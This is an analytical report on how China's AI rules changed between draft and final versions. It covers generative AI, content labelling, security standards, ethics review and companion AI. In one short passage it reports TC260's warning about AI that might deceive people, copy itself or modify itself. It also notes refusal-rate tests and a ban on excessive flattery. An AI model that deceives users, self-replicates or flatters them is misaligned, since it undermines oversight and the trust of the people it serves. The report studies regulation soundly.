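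Brussee's account of business pressure is also partly conjecture. Brussee writes that businesses "could have argued" that holding back Chinese AI was itself a security risk, but cites no company that made this argument to the CAC.

The best clues to private lobbying may be changes that helped companies but few people had called for in public. Neither the Han Kun lawyers nor the *China Daily* scholars asked the CAC to allow profiling of users or to limit the clause on addiction to minors. Both changes suit a company that wants people to use its chatbot often and wants to learn from what they type. Legal consistency could also explain the change on profiling, since Duan, Cai and Jin think the new wording fits the Personal Information Protection Law better. The public record does not show which reason led the CAC to make that change.

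#### The ministries that joined

The CAC issued the draft alone. The economic planning agency, the ministries of education, science and technology, industry, and public security, and the broadcasting authority also signed the final text. It assigns supervision to eight kinds of department, each within its own field, including the press and publication authority, which did not sign. Another new clause lets separate state rules on news, publishing, film and the arts take precedence, which protects the powers of agencies in those fields.

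The clauses on development look most like the work of these ministries. They cover computing power, public data, chips and research cooperation, which are matters for economic, science and industry officials and which the CAC had given little attention in its draft. The final text also adds the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress to its legal basis. No critic in the table above had asked for either change. Sun and Zeng had predicted in June that the science and industry ministries would play a significant part, since promoting AI was their job.

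The ministries may also explain why so much changed after publication. The CAC wrote the draft so quickly that it may have postponed some of the usual bargaining among ministries until the comment period. This would fit both the harsh draft and the quick rewriting, though no official account confirms it.

The decree mentions the CAC's adoption first and then the agreement of the six agencies, and it is dated seven weeks after the adoption. The ministries could have spent that time negotiating over the text or merely collecting signatures for a version they had already accepted, so the signatures alone do not prove that the ministries forced the CAC to give way.

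The public and the ministries are also hard to separate. Chen Zhi wrote in a newspaper as an independent expert, but Chen's institute belongs to the science ministry. The industry ministry's research institute worked with more than 40 organisations, including Baidu and SenseTime, to write China's first industry standards for generative AI products. These companies could therefore object publicly to a rule and also work on the objection with a body that reports to a ministry.

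#### The leadership's turn towards platform companies

On 12 July 2023, one day before the CAC published the measures, Premier Li Qiang met representatives of leading internet companies and voiced support for their industry. The planning agency endorsed several of their technology projects, especially in AI. This was a change of tone after a long campaign against the large platforms, and Jia and Wang present the softer AI rule as part of that change.

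The meeting cannot have changed the text, because the CAC had adopted the measures 50 days earlier and the decree was already two days old. At most, the leadership timed the publication to follow the meeting, so that companies received two pieces of good news in one week.

A wider change of mood could still have influenced the drafters in April and May. Sheehan connects the relaxed rules with worries about falling behind in AI, a weak economy and competition with other countries, according to a seminar notice from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. In May 2023, while the CAC was revising its draft, the Beijing city government published a plan that promised AI companies better access to computing power and public data, much as the final measures do. This support for AI helps to explain why officials were willing to listen to companies and the economic ministries, but not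 why they dropped the three-month deadline and kept the consent rule. To make those choices, the drafters needed someone who knew how the models worked and what the existing laws required.

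## The 2025 labelling measures and the technical standards

On 14 September 2024 the CAC published a draft of its next AI rule, measures on labelling AI-generated content, and TC260 published a draft technical standard on how to comply with it. Comments on the standard were open until 13 November, a month longer than comments on the measures. The final versions of both appeared on 14 March 2025, according to Inside Privacy (2025), and took effect on 1 September.

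The deep synthesis provisions already required labels but did not specify what a label should look like or what a platform should do with an unlabelled file. Public concern about fakes was also growing. In the month the draft came out, state television reported that criminals were using face-swapping to forge indecent photos for blackmail, according to the legal site Conventus Law.

The CAC published the final labelling measures 151 days after comments closed, more than twice as long as it took for the generative AI measures. The industry ministry, the police ministry and the broadcasting authority had joined as co-issuing agencies. The labelling measures were issued under a circular number, whereas the generative AI measures were issued as a decree. The labelling measures are therefore an administrative normative document, which cannot create penalties of its own.

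### Which duties changed

The consultation changed few of the duties. The table compares the draft, as Conventus Law and the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright described it, with the final text in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025). Their summaries are detailed enough to show changes in the duties, but not every change in wording.

| Subject | Draft, September 2024 | Final, March 2025 | Effect |
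|---|---|---|---|
| Issued by | CAC | CAC and three other agencies | More agencies |
| Services closed to the public | Expressly excluded | Excluded only through earlier rules | Probably the same |
| Visible labels | On content that might confuse the public | Same | Same |
| Hidden labels | In file data; watermarks encouraged | Same | Same |
| Platforms' checks | Three steps | Same three steps | Same |
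| Unlabelled output on request | Allowed, with logs kept for six months | Same | Same |
| App stores | Verify that an app has a labelling function | Ask whether an app offers generative AI; check its labelling documents | Looser |
| Enforcement | CAC | Internet, telecoms, police and broadcasting authorities | More agencies |

#### Visible and hidden labels

The visible label is for the audience. The final text requires it for the services listed in the deep synthesis provisions, such as chatbots, voice imitation and face-swapping, and specifies where it must appear in each medium. A video, for example, needs a notice on its opening screen and near the player. If a service lets users download or export what they have made, the file must carry the label too.

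The hidden label is for platforms and investigators. It is part of the metadata, the descriptive information stored inside a file, and contains the provider's name or code and a reference number for the item. An official who finds a forged video with its metadata intact can therefore ask the provider which user made it.

This restored the traceability duty that regulators had dropped from the deep synthesis provisions two years earlier. Tracing is now an official aim of the labels. In Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*, Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, lists it among the purposes of the measures. Comparing one draft with one final text can exaggerate what companies won, because regulators can bring a deleted duty back in a later rule.

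Metadata is a weak way to trace content because anyone can strip it by taking a screenshot. A watermark embedded in the image or sound is harder to remove, but both versions of the measures only encourage watermarks.

#### Platforms' checks

The most demanding new requirements apply to platforms where people post content. A platform must check each file for a hidden label and, if it finds one, tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If it finds no hidden label but the user declares the content to be AI-generated, it must tell viewers that the content might be. If there is neither a label nor a declaration but the platform detects signs of AI, it must tell viewers that it suspects the content is AI-generated. In all three cases, the platform must also add its own name or code and a reference number to the metadata.

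The draft contained the same three steps. They let the platform leave the post up with a notice, so they are milder than the duty to stop distributing unlabelled content, which the CAC cut from the deep synthesis provisions in 2022.

In November 2026, the Beijing Internet Court published a case about a platform's disputed detection of AI-written text. The platform decided that a user surnamed Tang had posted an AI-written answer without a label, hid the answer and banned Tang from posting for a day. Tang denied using AI. The platform told the court that software and then human reviewers had checked the answer, but refused to explain how, citing trade secrets. The court found it unreasonable to expect Tang to provide drafts or source files for a text written on the spot. It ordered the platform to restore the answer and delete the violation from Tang's record, because the platform controlled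 the evidence and had not given an adequate explanation.

The platform had relied on its user contract, and the punishment it imposed went further than the measures, which require only a notice. The measures do not say how a user can contest a wrong label, and users got help with this from a judge rather than from the consultation. The Chinese law article *AIGC标识义务的检视与定位* ("Review and Positioning of AIGC Labeling Obligations") lists the lack of remedies as a defect of the measures, along with overlapping responsibilities and inconsistent compliance standards.

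#### Unlabelled output and app stores

A provider may supply content without a visible label at a user's request if its contract makes the user responsible for labelling. The provider must keep the logs for at least six months. This helps film studios that do not want a notice across every frame. The exception covers only visible labels, so the file should still carry the hidden one. If a platform detects that hidden label when a studio posts the clip, it must add a notice.

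Only app stores had their duties clearly reduced. The draft required a store to verify that an app offered the required labelling function, which could mean testing the function. The final text requires the store to ask whether the app provides generative AI services and, if so, to check documents about its labels. App store operators had an obvious interest in this change, but it is unclear whether any asked for it. Officials may also have noticed on their own that a store cannot easily test every update of every app.

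### Who had asked for the rule

In a statement that zgm.cn reposted, the CAC says it was responding to broad public calls for special legislation, stronger technical supervision and firmer responsibility for platforms. This is the regulator's own account, and it didn't identify who made the calls. Such calls would explain why the CAC wrote the rule and why the platforms' duties survived, but they can't explain the change for app stores.

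A simpler explanation for the small number of changes is that labelling requirements had been in force since January 2023, so companies and regulators had already found many of the practical problems. TC260 had also published a draft labelling guide on 8 August 2023, with comments due by 11 August (Akin Gump, *Technical Committee Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standards*, 2023). By September 2024 the CAC was mostly combining existing requirements, whereas in April 2023 it had been guessing what chatbot companies could do.

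The result also fits Brussee's finding that CAC drafts on online content change little, although that study does not include the labelling measures. It fits less well with the link between the number of issuing agencies and the amount of change, since three more agencies signed the final text but little changed except the clause on who enforces it.

### The standard that took effect with the measures

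China's national standards are either mandatory, with numbers beginning "GB", or recommended, with numbers beginning "GB/T". The labelling standard, GB 45438-2025, is mandatory. According to Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, which translates the standard, mandatory standards have almost the force of law and can matter more to compliance staff than the law itself. The official text is dated 28 February 2025, a week before the measures it implements.

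The standard specifies what makes a label "conspicuous". The height of the lettering on an image or video must be at least 5% of the length of the shortest side, which is 54 pixels in a 1,080 × 1,920 image. On a video, the label must stay on screen for at least two seconds. Audio can carry a spoken notice or a short-long-short-short rhythm, which is Morse code for "AI". The standard also requires the metadata to contain a field called "AIGC", with the value 1 for content that is AI-generated, 2 for content that may be, and 3 for content that is suspected to be.

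The standard also affects who has to add visible labels, because the deep synthesis provisions left open which content might mislead the public. Conventus Law thought that ordinary images without faces and sounds other than human voices probably fell outside the duty, and that providers of these only had to offer users a labelling function. An appendix to the final standard lists image generators and music creation among typical services that may confuse the public. The appendix is only informative, but a company that ignored it would be taking a risk. The draft standard already covered text-to-image and text-to-video tools, according to *China's Action in Regulating AI-Generated Content*, a report by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. This widening therefore did not come from the consultation.

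SESEC also passed on questions that the European Union Chamber of Commerce had collected from European companies. The companies asked how to label content that is partly AI-generated and partly original, and how to choose between the three metadata categories. The final standard does not set a threshold for mixed content. It defines AI-generated content as anything that AI generates or synthesises, although the appendix refers to services that "significantly alter" content. The three categories match the three steps for platforms, which were already in the draft measures. The companies' questions therefore led to little visible change.

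One labelling requirement did become easier to meet, if the Conventus Law summary is accurate. The draft required every text label, even a small badge, to mention both AI and generation or synthesis. In the final standard, a superscript "AI" is enough.

### Who writes the standards

TC260 works under the CAC, and its secretariat is at a standards institute of the industry ministry. Its members come from government agencies, research institutes, universities and companies, and much of the drafting takes place in specialised working groups that organisations can apply to join. The legal scholar Hong Yanqing is a member and regularly helps to draft standards (Singer and Sheehan, 2026, *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*). Unlike people who email comments to the CAC, members can discuss a clause with the other drafters before the public sees it.

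Foreign-invested firms can take part in TC260's work, with limits. In 2016 the committee opened some working groups to foreign technology companies, including Microsoft, Intel, Cisco and IBM. The Foreign Investment Law, in force since 2020, promises foreign-invested companies equal participation in setting standards. But US trade officials have complained that foreign members struggle to take part in drafting, that not all of them can vote, and that some groups, such as the one on encryption, are closed to them.

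The CAC tightly controls the process. The foreword of the labelling standard states that the CAC, under its Party name, proposed the standard and manages it. The foreword lists no companies or universities as drafters, so outsiders cannot tell whose engineers chose the 5% rule.

#### Public comments and the World Trade Organization

The public can also comment on draft standards, but the time allowed varies. The mandatory labelling standard was open for comment for 60 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened Consultation on Mandatory National Standard Labeling method for content*. The 2023 labelling guide, which was not a national standard, was open for only three days.

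Foreign governments can sometimes also comment on Chinese standards through the World Trade Organization (WTO). Members must notify each other of planned technical regulations, including mandatory standards, that may significantly affect trade and do not follow an international standard. China uses this procedure for many goods. Its notice on pet-feed labels, published by the WTO (2025), allowed 60 days for comments and proposed that the standard take effect 24 months after approval. By comparison, companies had about six months to prepare for the AI labelling standard.

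It is unclear whether China notified the WTO of the AI labelling standard. It may have thought it had no duty to, because the WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade covers products and the standard regulates online services. Without a notification, foreign governments could still send comments to TC260 during the public comment period, but no formal procedure would require China to take them into account.

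### How the Basic Security Requirements brought back control

The final generative AI measures did not specify how much effort on training data and accuracy was enough. Singer and Sheehan point out that the measures also required respect for Core Socialist Values without giving companies any test to apply. TC260 supplied the tests in its Basic Security Requirements for generative AI services. It published a draft on 11 October 2023, took comments for two weeks and issued the final document on 29 February 2024. Providers must assess themselves against the document before they file a service with the authorities, and must submit the results.

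The document lists 31 risks in five groups, including violations of socialist values, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. Providers check samples against the list.

| What the provider tests | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
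| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

These numbers are strict, but engineers can meet them. A chatbot can give 100 bad answers in a test of 1,000 and still pass. Under the April 2023 draft, each of those answers would have been a violation. The last test protects users a little, because a company cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse every sensitive question.

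The standard did not restore everything the CAC had given up. It lists inaccurate answers as a risk only for services with high safety needs, such as medical information or psychological counselling. An ordinary chatbot may get a date wrong without breaching the standard, but it must pass detailed tests on political content. Standards have also been lenient about users' data. Singer and Sheehan write that the standards let companies collect conversations for training unless the user opts out.

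#### What changed between the versions

The final document kept the draft's core tests but changed several clauses. The draft required providers to blacklist any source of training data in which more than 5% of the content was illegal or harmful. The final document kept the 5% limit but dropped the blacklist, and it requires providers to check each source before and after collecting from it. The draft also barred companies from building on a foundation model that had not been filed with the authorities, and the final document specifies that this applies to third-party models.

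TC260 also added a passage on long-term dangers, in which it tells providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. Companies had no commercial reason to ask for this, so it probably came from scientists or officials. China also signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI in November 2023, between the draft and the final document, which may have contributed to the addition.

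The requirements later became a recommended national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025. This process included another public consultation in 2024, when companies that had already used the tests for their own filings could comment from experience. Although the standard is formally only recommended, a provider that wants approval for a public chatbot has little choice but to follow it.

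### Do standards offer more influence than comments on a rule?

Companies can probably influence the cost of compliance more by working on a standard than on the rule itself. A rule may require only "effective measures" or a "conspicuous" label, while the standard determines how many people a company must hire to check data, or how much of an image the label covers. Companies can contribute test results that ministry officials lack, and they often get several chances to do so. Geopolitechs links the decision to publish the labelling rule and its standard at the same time to the industry's frustration with vague regulations.

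Standards, however, can do little to change who is covered. When the CAC exempted research and internal use from the generative AI measures, it freed laboratories from all the tests that TC260 later wrote, which helped them more than a lower pass mark could have. Standards also seem to give companies little say over political content, where the tests are strictest.

There is also less evidence about influence on standards than on rules. Chinese scholars published their objections to the generative AI draft, but what companies say in working groups is not normally made public. The European companies' published questions about labelling are an exception. The questions achieved little, but the companies were asking for clarity and may have had less access than Chinese members.

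Consultations on rules and on technical standards increasingly overlap. In early 2026, while the CAC was still revising its draft on human-like interactive AI, TC260 was inviting submissions for the accompanying standard. A company that had failed to get a duty removed from the rule could therefore try to get it defined less strictly in the standard.

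## The AI ethics review measures of 2026

The CAC led the drafting of every AI rule compared so far, but the industry ministry led the drafting of the AI ethics review measures, which ten central bodies issued on 20 March 2026. Although the ministry's job is to help Chinese industry grow, its rule applies earlier in AI development than the generative AI measures do. It covers research and technical development that may pose ethical risks to areas such as human dignity, public order, health or the environment. The generative AI measures don't cover a laboratory that trains a model and never releases it, but that laboratory may still need an ethics review.

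The measures took effect the day they were issued, according to the Chinese text that the Institute of Physics, Chinese Academy of Sciences, reprinted in a newsletter. The ministry announced them only on 3 April, as Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reported, so they applied for two weeks before most developers could read them. Han Kun Law Offices, however, gives 2 April as the date of both publication and entry into force. Like the labelling measures, the ethics review measures carry a circular number and cannot create penalties of their own.

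### How a review runs

The 2026 measures build on general measures on science and technology ethics review that the science ministry and nine other bodies issued in 2023. These require universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies working in fields such as medicine or AI to set up an ethics committee if their research touches "sensitive" areas. Other organisations may choose whether to have one. Han Kun Law Offices complained in 2023 that nobody had defined the sensitive areas, and the 2026 measures do not define them either.

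Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, which translates the 2026 measures, concludes that every AI developer must have a committee. That seems too broad, because Article 9 refers back to the 2023 test and Article 12 lets an organisation without a committee send its project to an outside service centre.

A committee has at least seven members, including people from other organisations and experts in AI, ethics and law. The project leader submits a plan that describes the algorithms, data sources and expected users, together with a risk assessment and an emergency plan. The committee then has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes and review it again, or reject it. At least five members must attend, and two-thirds of those present must agree. An applicant has three working days to appeal. After approval, the committee checks the project at least once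 a year and can suspend or end it.

Some projects also need a second review by outside experts, which translators call "expert reconsideration" or "re-examination". A provincial department or a central ministry convenes at least five experts, none from the committee that approved the project, and responds within 30 days. The experts check whether the committee followed the law and weighed the risks reasonably. Under the 2023 measures, they must also consider the needs of China's technological development, so part of the debate between security and growth takes place during the review.

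### Which activities need the experts

The list attached to the 2026 measures has three entries:

- human-machine fusion systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- algorithm models, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with safety or health risks.

These entries cover some of the worries of AI safety researchers, but only narrowly. A highly autonomous system counts only if developers intend it for a risky setting. A driverless car would presumably qualify, but an AI agent that writes and runs code on a company's servers might not. A companion chatbot that strongly affects its users' emotions may not count as a "human-machine fusion system", a term the measures do not define. The list has no entry for models that could help someone make a biological weapon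 or that might copy themselves, although TC260 had warned about both in its 2024 requirements for chatbots.

The measures also contain a large exemption for developers whose work already goes through registration, filing or approval under the rules on deep synthesis, recommendation algorithms or generative AI. They can skip the expert review if that procedure covers ethics. The ministry says in its published explanation that this is meant to reduce the burden on companies. The second entry on the list covers nearly the same services as the CAC's filing duty. Most public chatbots could therefore avoid review by outside experts if officials accept that filing covers ethics, while unreleased research models have no filing that would exempt them.

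Officials may settle some of these questions in practice. In May 2026 the ministry launched a pilot programme in provinces that host national AI pilot zones, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). The article includes emotional dependence among the risks that made the programme necessary. The industry and science ministries can also change the list when they see a need, and the measures do not require them to consult the public first.

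### The general measures of 2023

The three entries on AI are older than the AI rule. The science ministry included them in its draft of the general measures, which was open for comment from 4 April to 3 May 2023, according to China Briefing's *Ethical Review of Science and Technology in China*. AGORA's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), an English version of that draft, lists seven activities. The four that are not about AI concern synthetic species, human stem cells in animal embryos, changes to human reproductive cells, and brain implants.

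The final version is dated 7 September 2023 and appeared a month later. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), a translation by a Georgetown University research centre, lists the same seven entries, but the one on reproductive cells now covers research that alters "the laws of genetics" as well as genetic material. The drafters also stopped calling the listed activities "high-risk" in the article that creates the list, but kept the duties attached to them.

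The rest of the text changed a little more. The clause on algorithms now also covered models, and it applied to their design, implementation and use instead of only their research and development. The final text also encouraged committees to seek certification and allowed people without an employer to commission a review. The English translation garbles this last point, but the official Chinese text is clear.

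One amendment looks like the work of a ministry. The draft let sector regulators apply their own ethics rules if these were "not lower" than the general standard. The final text only requires such rules to conform to the "spirit" of the measures. Han Kun's lawyers thought this gave regulators more freedom to adjust how strict a review is, and indirectly gave companies more room. The health commission had the most obvious interest in the change, because it and three other agencies had issued their own rules on medical research two months before the draft came out. It also signed the final measures, but no public record shows that it asked for the amendment.

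Han Kun's lawyers inferred from the unchanged scope that nobody had seriously disagreed with the draft, but the scope would also have stayed the same if the ministry had ignored objections.

### The AI draft and the final text compared

The industry ministry published its draft on 7 August 2025, according to CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026) and Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology opened consultation* (2025). Digital Policy Alert also gives a deadline of 22 September, which would make the comment period 47 days. China Law & Practice's *Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services (Trial Implementation)* (2025) dates the draft 22 August, which would make it 32 days. The ministry issued the final text 179 days after the deadline.

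The table compares CSET's translation of the draft with the Chinese final text and Geopolitechs' translation of it.

| Subject | Draft, August 2025 | Final, March 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issued by | Eleven bodies | Ten bodies | One fewer |
| Scope | AI research, development and other activities with ethical risks | Same | Same |
| Own ethics committee | Organisations with "the necessary prerequisites" | Organisations whose research is sensitive | Different test |
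| Principles | Include intellectual property and accountability | Drop both; add privacy and security | Recast |
| Risk assessment | Covers intended use, misuse and abuse | Covers expected use; adds monitoring and early warning | Mixed |
| Tracing faults | Identify the exact stage and who is responsible | Keep sufficient records of every stage | Looser |
| Privacy | Not a separate point of review | Separate point of review | Tighter |
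| Service centres | Could review a project and then re-review it | May not do both for one project | Tighter |
| Expert-review list | Three activities | Same three | Same |
| Exemption from expert review | Work already subject to filing or approval | Same | Same |
| Deadlines | 30 days for each review, 72 hours in emergencies | Same | Same |
| Small firms | More support on AI ethics | More support and services for ethics review | Slightly more specific |
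| Penalties | Name the science and technology progress law | Also name the cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws | Clearer |

The list's three entries did not change through two consultations and nearly three years of rapid progress in AI. Their Chinese wording in the ministry's explanation of the final rule is identical to the 2023 wording. The English versions from Geopolitechs and CSET differ slightly only because they are separate translations of the same Chinese sentences.

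#### Misuse and faults

The change that matters most for safety is that the final text drops the draft's requirement for applicants to assess the risks of "misuse, and abuse" of their technology. It mentions only expected applications. A committee can still ask about misuse, because the list of required materials is open-ended, but a developer who leaves it out would not break an explicit requirement. The new duty to describe monitoring and early warning measures partly makes up for this.

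The drafters also dropped the requirement that developers be able to trace a fault to one stage of the system and to the person responsible. In October 2025 Dai Yibin, a philosopher at Shanghai University, had quoted this clause in *Xinmin Evening News* while praising the draft for building ethics deeply into AI systems. The requirement would have been hard to meet, because a model's mistakes often come from a combination of its data, training and instructions. The CAC similarly dropped the duty to guarantee true output in 2023.

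#### Changes borrowed from the 2023 measures

Several other edits bring the AI rule closer to the general measures of 2023. The new point on privacy repeats almost word for word a 2023 phrase about collecting, storing, processing and using data. The test for who needs a committee is now the same as in 2023. The two deleted principles, intellectual property and accountability, are not among the 2023 principles. Either a commenter or a lawyer inside one of the ministries could have pointed out the inconsistencies.

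The new test for committees is stricter for some companies and looser for others. Under the draft, a small company doing sensitive research could have argued that it lacked the means to run a committee. The final measures require it to have one, but don't require one of a rich company whose AI work is harmless.

The ban on service centres reviewing the same project twice closes a gap in the draft, which would have allowed a centre to check its own decision. The general measures already barred committee members from doing this. A small firm that relies on a centre may have to deal with two bodies instead of one.

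The list of penalty laws may have grown for a reason other than the consultation. In October 2025 the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law to add an article on AI that calls for better ethical norms. The law's penalties would have applied to violations of it anyway.

#### Support for small firms

Small firms gained little from the consultation. Both the draft and the final text call for more support for them, but neither sets a budget or exempts companies below a certain size. The most useful help is probably the service centres, which were already in the draft and save a start-up from having to find seven committee members. The draft also encouraged developers to share ethics technologies, intellectual property and datasets as open source, but the final text mentions only datasets.

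### The industry ministry and the CAC

In its explanation, the industry ministry describes the review procedure, the expert list and the support for firms, but not the comments it received or what it did with them. Outsiders therefore know no more about these comments than about those sent to the CAC.

The industry ministry loosened its rule less than the CAC loosened the generative AI measures, even though a ministry responsible for growth might be expected to loosen a rule after hearing from companies. It probably had fewer concessions left to make, because the draft already included the exemption for filed services, the service centres and a whole chapter on promoting AI ethics services. The drafters also had a working procedure to copy. Wei Yiming, an expert quoted in Yao's *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (2026), calls the rule an "extension, refinement and improvement" of the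 existing framework.

The agencies had also joined earlier than they usually do with CAC rules. The AI ethics draft already named eleven bodies, including the economic planning agency, the central bank and the CAC itself under its Party name. If these bodies had settled most of their disputes before the draft was published in August 2025, they had little reason to reopen the compromise after the public saw it. This would also explain why a rule with ten issuers changed so little, although Brussee found that CAC rules with more issuers tend to change more. How much a rule changes may depend more on how many agencies join after the draft than on the total number.

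The evidence for a general difference between the two regulators is weak. Only one of the two pairs of draft and final rules comes from the industry ministry, since the science ministry led the 2023 measures. The pairs are also not independent, because the 2026 AI measures copy their procedure and list from the general 2023 measures. Counting the unchanged list twice would exaggerate officials' resistance to changing it. The rules also differ from the CAC's in subject and in how heavily they burden companies. Having to set up an ethics committee is a nuisance for a chatbot company, whereas a duty to guarantee true answers could have stopped it from launching.

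The two pairs show that a rule can change little after consultation even when the CAC is not in charge and the lead ministry wants the industry to grow. A better test would be a draft that the industry ministry published alone, on a new subject, with expensive duties for companies.

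## The 2026 measures on human-like AI companions

The CAC's 2026 measures on human-like interactive AI cover services that simulate a personality and interact emotionally with users, such as AI companions. The subject was new, and the draft would have imposed expensive duties on companies. Unlike the ethics measures, these measures changed a lot between the draft and the final text.

The CAC published the draft alone on 27 December 2025 and took comments by email and letter until 25 January 2026. It published the final text on 10 April, 75 days after the comment deadline, jointly with the economic planning agency, the industry ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator. The measures took effect on 15 July. Because they are a decree, they can set their own fines, unlike the labelling and ethics measures.

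### Why the CAC wanted the rule

The CAC's draft restricted companion AI even though the State Council's 2025 "AI+" plan had called for its faster development. Li Qiangzhi, of a research institute under the industry ministry, cited that plan in an official commentary published with the draft, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* Li hoped that companions would help build a "warmer" intelligent society, but warned of leaked intimate data, emotional dependence, and weak age checks and content filters.

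Dong and Wang (2026), law scholars at Xiamen University, cite state media reports from June 2025 that AI chat apps such as Zhumengdao had induced a 10-year-old girl to cut her wrist. In June 2025, the Shanghai office of the CAC summoned Zhumengdao over vulgar content that harmed minors, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors*. Li also pointed to lawsuits in the United States against the companion service Character.AI.

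Companies had a lot of money at stake. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) cites industry estimates that put the Chinese market for AI companions at 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) in 2025. Sixth Tone reported that two leading chatbot developers, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, filed for stock market listings in Hong Kong at about the time the draft came out. MiniMax had withdrawn a companion app, Glow, from several app stores in 2023 because of pornographic content.

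### The draft and the final text compared

The table compares the official Chinese draft, reposted by the news site Huanqiu, with the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the final text.

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final, April 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issued by | CAC | CAC and four other agencies | More agencies |
| Scope | Human-like services with "emotional interaction" | Only "continuous" emotional interaction; names five kinds of tool that fall outside without it | Looser |
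| Guiding principle | Prevent "abuse and loss of control" | Equal weight for development and security | Recast |
| Training on users' conversations | Separate consent for all of them | Separate consent for sensitive personal information only | Looser |
| Content of training data | Must reflect traditional Chinese culture | Not mentioned | Looser |
| Emergency contacts | Required from minors and elderly users | Required from all users, with their age | Tighter |
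| Users who mention suicide | Human staff take over; provider alerts contacts | Provider steps in and alerts contacts | Looser |
| Virtual partners and relatives for minors | Guardian's consent | Banned | Tighter |
| Other companion services for minors | Guardian's consent up to 18 | Guardian's consent up to 14 | Looser for ages 14 to 17 |
| Minors' chat records | Guardians can have them deleted | No such right for guardians | Looser |
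| Imitating elderly users' relatives | Banned | Not mentioned | Cut |
| Flattering users | Not mentioned | Banned if excessive and harmful | Added |
| Two-hour reminder | Tells users to pause | Tells users to watch the time | Much the same |
| Leaving a conversation | Companion services must not block it | All covered services must not block it | Tighter |
| User numbers that trigger a security assessment | 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly | Same | Same |
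| Serious risks involving users | Report to the authorities | Not mentioned | Looser |
| Own fines | None | 10,000 to 200,000 yuan | Added |

### Which chatbots count

The draft's definition could have covered nearly every public chatbot, since most of them write in a friendly tone and will console a grieving user. Early in the comment period, Jia Weiheng and Long Jiwei of Han Kun Law Offices noted that the definition relied on the term "emotional interaction", which might need further explanation. Geopolitechs asked whether an assistant for practising a foreign language would count.

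Hong Yanqing, the legal scholar who helps TC260 draft standards, offered a detailed answer, which Singer and Sheehan summarise. Hong proposed three criteria:

1. The system can recognise emotions, and this function is switched on.
2. What it recognises affects its replies.
3. It has a "structured empathetic style".

A dialogue that met any two of these criteria would count as emotional interaction. A customer-service bot that detected anger and softened its replies would meet the first two, so the rule would apply to that dialogue. A cheerful homework bot that ignored the pupil's mood would meet at most the third, so the rule would not apply.

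The CAC instead limited the final text to continuous emotional interaction, giving emotional care, companionship and support as examples. The text excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research unless they involve continuous emotional interaction. It would no longer cover the angry customer's conversation, but it would still cover a tutoring app that also acted as a pupil's confidant.

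The measures still do not define "emotional interaction". Dong and Wang call the concept highly abstract and warn that a broad reading would raise costs for harmless services and spread regulators too thinly. They suggest four signs of a continuing emotional relationship: the exchange continues over many rounds, the system adapts to the user, it goes beyond a task into comfort or companionship, and its main purpose is to build a relationship. An inspector could judge most of this from the product and its conversations. Hong's first two criteria are harder to check because they depend on how the system works internally, and a language model may respond to emotion without any separate function for recognising it.

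The final text also dropped the draft's definition of a provider. Dong and Wang point out that this makes it unclear whether the duties cover a company that only supplies the underlying model for someone else's companion app. The 2022 deep synthesis provisions had distinguished such suppliers from providers.

Companies had to decide which features the measures covered. Doubao and Qwen, China's two largest consumer AI apps, had about 345 million and 166 million monthly users in March 2026. Both discontinued their custom AI personas on 15 July, and Tencent had removed them from its chatbot Yuanbao on 30 June. All three kept their general assistants. Doubao's owner, ByteDance, gave users until 15 October to move their data to Maoxiang, its separate companion app. The narrower scope therefore protected ordinary chatbots, but their owners removed a popular feature rather than risk a dispute over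 it.

### Consent to train on conversations

The draft required companies to get users' separate consent before training models on their conversations. Existing Chinese standards allow such training by default if users can opt out. The difference is large because few people change default settings. If one user in 20 did, a company could train on the conversations of 95% of its users under the existing standards, but only 5% under the draft. Geopolitechs described real conversations as among the most valuable material for improving a model, and warned that the draft would make them almost impossible to obtain.

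The final text requires separate consent only for sensitive personal information in the conversations. The Personal Information Protection Law already requires separate consent to process such information, so the clause adds little to companies' duties. It may still be awkward for companion apps, because people tell a companion about their depression or medication more often than they tell a coding assistant. A company must either find and remove those passages or ask for consent.

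Geopolitechs had also doubted that companies could put the clause about traditional Chinese culture into practice. The final text drops the clause but still requires training data to fit Core Socialist Values.

### Users who talk about suicide

Under the draft, a company had to recognise users' emotional states, prepare template replies for dangerous situations, and have a person take over the conversation if a user explicitly raised suicide or self-harm. Singer and Sheehan called the takeover "striking and logistically complicated". If one in 10,000 of a service's ten million daily users mentioned suicide, for example, staff would have to take over 1,000 conversations a day. Singer and Sheehan also report an objection from Jeremy Daum of China Law Translate, who said that another person suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private might make the crisis worse.

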